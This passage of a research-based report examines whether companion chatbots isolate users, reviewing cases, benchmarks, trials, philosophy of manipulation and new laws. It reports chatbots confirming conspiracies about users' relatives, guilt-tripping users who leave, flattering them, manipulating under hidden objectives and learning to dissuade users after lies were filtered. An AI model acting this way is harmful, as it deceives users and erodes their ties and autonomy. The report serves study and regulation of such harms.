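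There is little other evidence of chatbots asking users to keep the relationship secret. The young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study described jealousy, guilt and unwanted sexual messages, but the researchers do not report any companion telling its user to hide the relationship. In the one clear case of concealment, the woman with the jealous companion passed her boyfriend off to it as a friend. Chen and Hiniker also note that people may be ashamed of loving an AI. A user who tells nobody out of shame is as cut off from advice as one whose chatbot asked for secrecy.

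The INTIMA and CoMPASS benchmarks can't supply the missing evidence, because neither scores replies for urging secrecy. An audit could test for it by having simulated users ask whether they should tell a parent or friend about the chatbot.

### Controlling information

An abusive partner can lie about a victim's friends and keep her from finding out the truth. Chatbots have done something like the lying. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude told a user that they were the target of a conspiracy, sometimes one involving relatives or colleagues. It used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about events as ordinary as a technical glitch. These users usually raised the suspicion themselves and built on each confirmation. Some then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most went on believing what they had been told.

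In 2025 a shared version of such beliefs spread among users on Reddit and other sites. The writer Adele Lopez described it that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Chatbots, most often GPT-4o, took on mystical personas and wrote about awakening and recursion. Users posted the personas' manifestos, along with prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona. The trend became known as spiralism, after the spirals that kept appearing in these texts.

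It had no leader and nobody lived under its rules, though journalists called it a cult. Its followers talked to one another as well as to their chatbots, so some of them gained new human contacts, but its language may have estranged them from people they already knew. The evidence consists of what believers chose to post, so it can't show how many believers there were or how many relationships suffered.

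Models can also distort the truth more subtly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with each model advising a simulated user over four turns. An AI judge scored 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10. Obscuring the facts, undermining the user's perspective and fostering dependency averaged between 2 and 3, while emotional blackmail averaged below 1. No model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations.

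Emotional blackmail and dependency were the strategies most closely associated with simulated users giving in. But the researchers had given the models a hidden objective, and the judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. The scores therefore reflect what models will do for someone else's purposes, such as a company's, more than what they do unprompted.

None of these studies found a chatbot that blocked a user's access to other sources or spread false stories about the user among friends. A user whose chatbot says his sister is dishonest can still call her, though he may not want to if he believes the chatbot.

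### What selected logs leave out

Lawsuits and diaries can show what companion chatbots are capable of, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Plaintiffs quote the messages that support their case, and diary keepers include the ones they remember and are willing to share. Chen and Hiniker found some of their participants through public posts about their relationships with chatbots, and asked them for disagreements and other key moments. Nguyen and colleagues searched donated conversations for isolation and confirmed no case of it. A few dozen lawsuits among hundreds of millions of users could mean that the problem is very rare, or that it is common but seldom ends in court.

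Larger samples have gaps too. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, but only of a general assistant, and they analysed each conversation separately. A chatbot that belittled a user's sister once a week for a year would appear in their data as scattered remarks, most of them too mild to count as severe. Coercive control has to be judged by the pattern of behaviour, which only a complete history would show.

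The logs also don't show whether a message came from engagement training or imitation, and they are even weaker evidence of its effect on the user. Shamblin was already avoiding calling his mother when ChatGPT told him he didn't have to. If it had replied differently, he might have called her, or he might have closed the app.

In these studies, the user often led the conversation. The simulated users in CoMPASS were instructed to keep escalating even when the chatbot discouraged them, and INTIMA's messages came from users who were already attached. Singh and colleagues say that their benchmark does not test whether a chatbot starts such behaviour itself. In Sharma and colleagues' data, too, users mostly asked for the judgements they received.

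In the farewell audit, by contrast, the pressure came from the app. The simulated user wanted only to leave and had exchanged just four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The app also pressured one young woman through notifications she received in her boyfriend's city, but hers is a single case, and her companion chatbot had months of conversation to draw on.

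## Whether chatbot use weakens outside ties

Chat logs can record a chatbot criticising a user's sister, but they can't show whether the user then sees less of her. Researchers have studied this through surveys of chatbot users and experiments lasting from a few days to four weeks. In the surveys, heavy users tend to have less contact with other people. The experiments are better at showing cause. Most have found only small changes in how people feel about their relationships or whom they would ask for advice, and the clearest change in actual contact came from one that took away access to chatbots.

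### Heavy use and reverse causation

People who use companion chatbots more tend to have smaller social networks, according to the survey in *Chatbot Companionship* (2024). The researchers caution that heavy use may crowd out friends, or that people with few friends may use chatbots more to fill the gap (reverse causation).

Reverse causation alone can produce a large difference in social contact between heavy chatbot users and other people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are isolated and spend one evening a week with friends, while the other 700 spend four. Half the isolated people and a tenth of the sociable ones become heavy chatbot users, and chatbot use doesn't change how often anyone sees friends. The 220 heavy users then average about 2 evenings a week with friends, against 3.4 for everyone else. Similarly, recruits to the Unification Church often had weak outside ties before they joined.

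For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some also kept diaries or gave later interviews. One participant worked from home, had little contact with the outside world and used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another had stopped therapy because of the cost. Several had moved for work or study and lost touch with friends and therapists at the same time. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support and did not replace anyone. But one took complaints to a chatbot to avoid tiring out friends and family, which might protect those relationships or make them shallower.

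*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of chatbot involvement went with 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen for anyone. The heaviest users at the start were also less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they still don't know how the 63% who didn't return would have answered.

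*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. This pattern could have another cause. For example, moving to a new town might separate someone from their friends in March and lead them to a chatbot in June.

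Surveys of couples are open to the same doubt. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* links such use to less stable relationships and poorer communication, but people who are unhappy with their partners have more reason to look for a simulated one. Most regular users hadn't been fully open with their partners about it, and that secrecy could damage a relationship even if the chatbot never asked for it.

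### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Random assignment deals with reverse causation because lonely people are as likely as sociable people to end up in either group. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether a flattering chatbot affects how people see their friends and family. They ran five studies with 3,075 US adults in total and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The two main versions of the chatbot, both running on GPT-4o, were a flattering one that supported whatever the user thought and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

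In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when they needed advice. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from people close to them than from AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who got the flattering version said it gave them no more information, but more of the understanding and reassurance that people in the first study had preferred to get from those close to them.

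In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with the chatbot and then imagined taking it to a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to make this person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

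In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where blind agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with neutral | Effect size (d) |
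|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking friends and family, not the chatbot, for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |

By the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56% of the time. Both groups were fairly satisfied on average.

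The satisfaction result compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. It doesn't show that the flattering chatbot left people less satisfied than no chatbot would have, because the neutral one might have raised satisfaction slightly.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery changed the standard by which people judged their friends. Thibaut and Kelley would have called this a rise in the comparison level. On average, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the flattered group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers controlled only which chatbot people used, and not how understood they felt, so this part of the explanation is less secure than the difference in satisfaction.

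In a separate study of 1,099 people who discussed conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the flattering chatbot turned people against those they had quarrelled with. After one conversation, people who had used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were just as willing to see that person's side. Cheng and colleagues had found that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. These results can both be true, because someone can decide not to apologise without thinking worse of the other person. Blame might also build up over several weeks of flattery.

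In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. Training a chatbot on such choices would reward flattery, even though the people choosing it might end up less satisfied with their friends.

### Personalised and affectionate chatbots

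Traits other than flattery might also affect outside ties. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how much a chatbot knows about its user. Their results cover 992 people who talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

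Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. People who had used the unpersonalised chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other humans, but those whose chatbot knew their survey answers did not. After adjusting for initial ratings, this last group was 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group (d = 0.29). It was also 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends (d = 0.25), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

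Random assignment supports attributing the difference between groups to the chatbots, but it doesn't show that talking to AI made people less comfortable with human advice. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and ratings might have fallen anyway after a week of thinking about difficult relationships. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a file of survey answers feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days.

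In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They made five versions by adjusting a Llama model's internal activity. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In one trial, 2,026 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people each had a single conversation with one version and answered questions a month later.

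People who used the warmer versions for four weeks were sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt better understood, by 10.3 points, and relied on the chatbot more, by 2.7 points. They found it 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Sadness when conversations ended grew over the four weeks, mostly in the last one, when people were about to lose access. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest.

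People grew more attached to a chatbot while enjoying its warmth less, and Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from a month of use. These findings are some evidence that warmth increases dependence on the chatbot. But a person can miss a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before, so attachment isn't evidence of displacement.

### Loneliness and time with other people

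Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe another four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which measured how lonely people felt and how much they socialised. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

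Across all the groups, people finished slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The regression coefficient was −0.02 for each, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4 and socialising from 0 to 5. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. People who used a voice chatbot were less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04, but the engaging voice had no clear effect on socialising (0.03, p = 0.09). The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent chatting, which depended on the type of chatbot, so the comparisons don't show the full effect of the randomly assigned type.

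In the trial's best-known result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic, and participants chose how long to chat beyond five minutes. Someone whose friends were away that month, for example, might have chatted for longer.

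Loneliness and contact with other people can also change independently. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that chatbots made people less lonely, based on experiments that included a seven-day comparison with a control condition. That is a benefit, but it could also remove a reason to call a friend. A trial described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for even a stranger. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues followed nearly 300 first-term university students for two weeks. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, but those who talked to a highly supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

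According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found that using a companion had no overall effect on social health, loneliness or human relationships compared with controls. Four weeks after the study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

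*Love, Actually?* (2026), a trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues on AI companions and real-life romantic relationships, points the other way. Chen and Hiniker, who cite it, write that for some populations a relationship with a companion "siphons time and energy away from relationships with other people." That would be direct evidence of displacement, but they summarize the trial in one sentence, without giving the populations, the comparison group or the size of the effect. An effect found only in some groups can also be due to chance, especially if the researchers didn't choose those groups in advance.

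### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

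Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), saw others in person more often (0.18) and felt they had more social support (0.10). The difference in hours spent socialising was unclear overall but grew over the two weeks. The two-week group spent no less time working.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. These exchanges may matter more for the relationship than for the help itself. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people instead, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

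The result has several weak points. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who agreed to give up AI for two weeks may have reported becoming more sociable because they expected to. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. People who lose a familiar tool may also ask for help in ways they wouldn't if they had never had it. The reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks later, at 0.16 standard deviations, although recorded ChatGPT use no longer differed clearly between the groups. Something other than reduced AI use may have sustained it, or the people who answered the last survey may have been unusual.

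### Closer to substitution than sabotage

Zhao and colleagues' results look like substitution, but the AI assistants had mostly supplied practical help rather than the affection that writers on companion chatbots usually worry about.

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is harder to classify. The flattering chatbot substituted for friends by providing understanding, and users then valued their time with friends a little less. The dependence equation counts this as worse alternatives, much as it would after sabotage. But the chatbot seems to have made friends less valuable by comparison rather than by turning users against them. Users also spent as much time with others as before, so three weeks of flattery did not isolate them in the ordinary sense.

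None of these trials tested sabotage well. To do that, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that disparages their friends or complains when they go out, and an ethics board might reasonably refuse to approve such a study.

### What short trials on volunteers miss

Trials also tend to use safer chatbots than the ones that cause most concern. Akbulut and colleagues rewrote their chatbot's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes made conversations more emotional. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, which takes little time away from friends. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes.

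The people most dependent on chatbots may never enter a trial. Zhao and colleagues accepted only users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone in love with a companion chatbot would probably refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social networks didn't respond more strongly to flattery, but their volunteers may have included few people with almost no ties.

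An average can also hide serious harm to a small minority, like the 2% of simulated users that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. Suppose people spend three evenings a week with others, with a standard deviation of two, and a chatbot causes 2% of its users to lose two of those evenings. The average falls by only 0.04 of an evening, an effect size (d) of 0.02. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people across four groups.

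Friendships usually take longer than a month to fade. A friend may put up with several refused invitations before giving up, so a trial that ends after the second refusal would record no loss. Zhang and colleagues add that when people withdraw, their friends lose company too, which a survey of chatbot users alone can't detect.

One finding suggests that effects build up over time. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness when they gave up AI, while how much they used it each day made no difference. The longer-term users may have lost more of the habit of turning to other people, and so had more to regain. But the experiment did not randomize how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

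## Whether isolation without intent is still manipulation or control

A chatbot could lead someone to lose a friendship without anyone at the company intending it. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended influence can be manipulation. Lawmakers have also differed on how much an abuser or a company must have intended.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten ways a man called Irving might get a woman called Tonya to drop her plans. He could make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know he will sulk. Many philosophers define manipulation by what Irving is trying to do. In an influential account from 1996, Robert Noggle called it an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states, for example by getting the person to believe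 something false. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, explains why most such accounts require an intention. Alice has been scrolling through photos of her friends at parties and feels that her life is dull. Her friend Brandon, who doesn't know this, invites her to a concert, and she accepts. Her mood has distorted her choice, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her. Now suppose the invitation is an advertisement, and the site's algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on concert adverts after seeing such photos. This seems worse, but it is hard to say whose intention makes it worse. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its staff, and each employee may honestly say they never foresaw the effect.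 It is even more controversial whether an algorithm can intend anything.

Some philosophers think manipulation requires less than conscious intent. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and that he may not be aware of this aim. By that standard, a man who has learned by trial and error that sulking keeps his girlfriend at home is manipulating her. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to.

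Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that influence can be manipulative even if nobody intends to manipulate. He counts influence as manipulative if it aims to be effective and its form isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. An aim can be a function, such as a "watch next" button's function of keeping people watching. Klenk's example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs whichever sells most. If that page tricks customers, the owner's indifference to how it works is enough to make it manipulative, even if he has never looked at it.

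Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about her sister, and it replies that her sister is selfish. On Klenk's account, the reply is manipulative if training made it likely because users respond to such replies, and not because the replies help them judge their sisters. This holds even if the sister is selfish. The account covers sabotage and flattery equally, since both rely on whatever gets a response.

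Klenk acknowledges that his account may count every generative AI system as manipulative, because none of them produces text in order to reveal reasons. Sound advice on a tax return would then be manipulation if training had favoured it only because users liked it. He suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A chatbot built to help the user think might have asked how the quarrel looked to her sister, and the difference between that reply and the actual one would be a sign of indifference. The tax advice might be the same either way.

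Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), propose a narrower condition, which Graff quotes. A feature of a person or machine manipulates someone only if it is there partly because it tends to have that influence. Brandon would have sent his invitation whatever Alice's mood, so he didn't manipulate her. The advertisement appeared because of its effect on people in her mood, so it may be manipulative. Graff objects that the outputs of complex learning systems are often impossible to explain, and that this shouldn't excuse a company from blame. He therefore sets aside whether the influence is manipulation and argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He considers such influence a kind of negligence.

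### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary in which of four features they include, according to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The four are:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects its objective.
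- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A chatbot may do harm without any incentive to weaken the user's friendships, for example by imitating a possessive boyfriend from a novel. Another may have that incentive but never isolate users, because it had too little data or training to learn that doing so is rewarded.

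A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent could include accidents. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries behaviours at random during training and happens on one that is covert, harmful and rewarding. It seems premature to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently. Kenton and colleagues leave out intent but require that the person's response benefit the system's objective, which excludes errors. Including intent is also difficult, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

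Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. In their view, someone who notices the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This fits guilt trips badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can hardly fail to notice nagging or a guilt trip, yet usually call both manipulation. A user whose companion chatbot says "I exist solely for you" as she logs off can see what the message is meant to do. She may not know that the company has tested whether such messages keep people online, so whether the influence is covert depends on what she would have to know to count as having noticed it.

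Harm is hard to judge because it requires deciding what the user's life would have been like without the chatbot and which changes are bad. A user who drops a friend on a chatbot's advice may be lonelier, or may be better off because the friend was a bully.

### A formal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a more exact way to decide what a system intends. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of Alice's car is a side effect, because he would still want the fire if her car were going to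 be destroyed anyway.

In the invented reward model, the chatbot gave up reward to weaken a user's friendships, and under the test this weakening counts as intended. If the friendships were going to weaken at the same pace even if the chatbot stayed neutral, staying neutral would be worth about 14.7 and undermining them about 12.1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The chatbot would then have no reason to say anything against her friends.

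By contrast, the flatterer trained only on each day's reward would flatter the user even if her friendships were going to weaken anyway, so any loss of friends is a side effect, like Alice's car. This chatbot does intend to get her approval, since it would gain nothing by flattering her if she were going to approve anyway.

Changing the horizon can turn that side effect into an intended outcome. Suppose flattery always earns an extra 0.2 in approval a day, and training now uses a discount factor of 0.9. Flattering her is worth about 16.7. Staying neutral would be worth 14.7 if her ties were going to weaken anyway, and 12 if the extra approval were guaranteed but her ties stayed strong. Neutrality would be as good as flattery only if both the extra approval and the weakening of her ties were guaranteed.

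Ward and colleagues refine their definition for such cases. They describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three. Similarly, the long-horizon flatterer intends both to please the user and to weaken the user's ties to other people. Its messages could match the short-horizon flatterer's word for word, so a reader couldn't tell the two apart from a transcript.

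### Testing a real chatbot for intention

Ward and colleagues also have a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers make an outcome certain in advance and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat, but recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. On this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

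The method can mislead when applied naively. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The test would then imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that naming C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

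An experiment on isolation would face the same problem. Researchers could tell a companion chatbot that its user has lost touch with all his friends and see whether it stops criticising them. But it might stop only because it responds politely to any bad news, so they would need to compare the change with its response to another misfortune, such as the user losing his job.

Rewarding a system for an outcome also doesn't prove that the system intends it. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. The program had been rewarded for collecting coins throughout training, but it didn't intend to collect them in this test.

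A chatbot trained on month-long engagement might similarly learn a fixed habit of criticising users' friends and keep it up with users who have none. It would then fail the behavioural test for intention, because its behaviour doesn't change once the ties are gone. Yet the habit would exist because it had weakened other users' ties, which is the kind of explanation Pepp and colleagues look for. If the company retrained the chatbot on users whose friendships could not be affected, the habit would not increase engagement and should not develop. The training process responds to the guaranteed outcome even if the finished chatbot doesn't. Whether to call this the chatbot's intention depends partly on whether we choose to count the training process as part of the system.

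### Whether this sense of intent matters morally

A user who has lost a friend is no better off if the loss was a side effect. But intention, in Ward and colleagues' sense, still matters for preventing the loss, because a system that intends an outcome may find another way to reach it. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about failed bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Removing flattery from the short-horizon flatterer should end the damage its flattery does, but a chatbot with a long horizon might turn to guilt or secrecy instead.

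How much intent matters to blame depends on what makes manipulation wrong. If it is wrong because of the harm it does, an unintended loss of friends counts as much as an intended one. But many philosophers think manipulation can be wrong even when it helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who manipulates Tonya so that she doesn't go back to an abusive partner. This may be right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. One explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate, using reasons as what Claudia Mills calls "causal levers", whether or not they are good reasons.

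That explanation seems to require an attitude towards the user, which a chatbot may not have. The people at the company do have attitudes, and choosing replies purely by how long they keep users talking is a fair example of treating reasons as mere tools for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

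The test also covers only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes side effects that someone was almost certain would happen. A person who blows up an airliner for the insurance on the plane may not want to kill the passengers, but it is still murder. Bob is also to blame for what happened to Alice's car, because he knew what the fire would do. A company that knows its chatbot's flattery leads users to lose friends, and keeps the flattery because users like it, is in much the same position as Bob. If the company doesn't know, its blame depends on whether it should have found out.

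### What coercive control offences require

In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence to repeatedly or continuously behave in a controlling or coercive way towards a partner or relative, with a serious effect on that person. The prosecution must show that the accused knew the behaviour would have such an effect, or that a reasonable person with the same information would have known. The words "designed to" in official definitions may still bring purpose into a case, but the accused can't escape conviction just by saying that they never realised how their behaviour affected the other person.

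Under the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, behaviour towards a partner or former partner can be abusive if its purpose is to isolate them from friends, relatives or other support. It can also be abusive without that purpose, if a reasonable person would think it likely to isolate them. In either case, the prosecution must also prove that the accused intended to cause physical or psychological harm or was reckless about causing it.

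Both offences cover only people in close relationships, so they don't apply to a chatbot or the company behind it. But they show that lawmakers with abusive partners in mind chose not to require a plan to isolate someone. Because there is little evidence about what abusers plan, that requirement might have let many of them go free.

The "ought to know" standard is harder to apply to a company. If it means what a reasonable person would conclude from the same information, a company that measures return visits but never asks about users' friends is less at fault than one that asks. Under Graff's version, a company is at fault if it "should have known" of a predictable risk, so it has less reason to avoid finding out. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that some of the risk is already foreseeable, because vulnerable people are likely to trust therapy chatbots and may have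 no other source of advice. He expects harm to build up over weeks, months or years of conversations that each seem insignificant.

### Purpose and effect in chatbot laws

The European Union's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but the word "purposefully" makes intent relevant again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that purpose needn't mean humanlike reasoning. It cites a definition in which a system aims for an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A chatbot that can't tell whether a user still sees her friends would fail the second condition, however much it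 gained from her isolation. Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long manipulative conversations, although the Act covers harm that accumulates.

China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered both purpose and effect. It told providers not to make replacing social interaction a design goal, and it separately barred services that damage people's relationships. Oregon's SB 1546, also from 2026, places its duties on whoever operates an AI companion, with extra rules for minors, so responsibility doesn't depend on whether the program can intend anything.

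The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains the closest match to the isolating tactics. It requires operators that know a user is under 18, or that direct their chatbot at minors, to take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques". The bill lists eight of these, and only some mention design.

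| Technique listed in the Washington bill | Must it be "designed to" have an effect? |
|---|---|
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave | No |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | No |
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | No |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership | No |
| Asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship | No |
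| Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive emotional reliance on the chatbot | Yes |
| Excessive praise that fosters attachment or prolongs use | Yes |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | Yes |

The list therefore includes guilt-inducing farewells and advice to keep something from one's parents, whatever produced them. For isolation, it covers only outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends". This qualification is sensible because a chatbot that tells a teenager to stay away from a violent uncle also separates her from family. But it leaves unclear what counts as design when no person wrote the reply.

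### What "designed to" could mean

The narrowest reading requires that someone at the company wanted minors to be isolated. It would cover lines a scriptwriter wrote to isolate them, but almost no behavior that emerged from training.

Under a functional reading, the question would be whether training or product testing favoured the output because it isolated people. The reading would cover the undermining chatbot in the reward model and a version that won a month-long test by making users lonelier. It would not cover the short-horizon flatterer, or a jealous character copied from fiction unless later testing had kept that character for its isolating effect. To prove a case, a regulator would need the company's training and test records, and possibly new experiments like Ward and colleagues'.

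The third possibility is to judge the words themselves. "Your sister never really listens, but I do" looks like an attempt to set someone against her sister, whether the chatbot learned to say it through training over a long horizon or from a romance novel. A regulator could apply this test using only transcripts, but it would miss almost all substitution. It could also condemn good advice, and as Klenk observes, the same words can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

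No court has yet had to choose, and the rest of the bill may make the choice less important. The operator must take reasonable measures, and it can fail to do so without intending to isolate anyone. The list of techniques also begins with "including", so a court might treat it as examples and extend the ban to other manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship.

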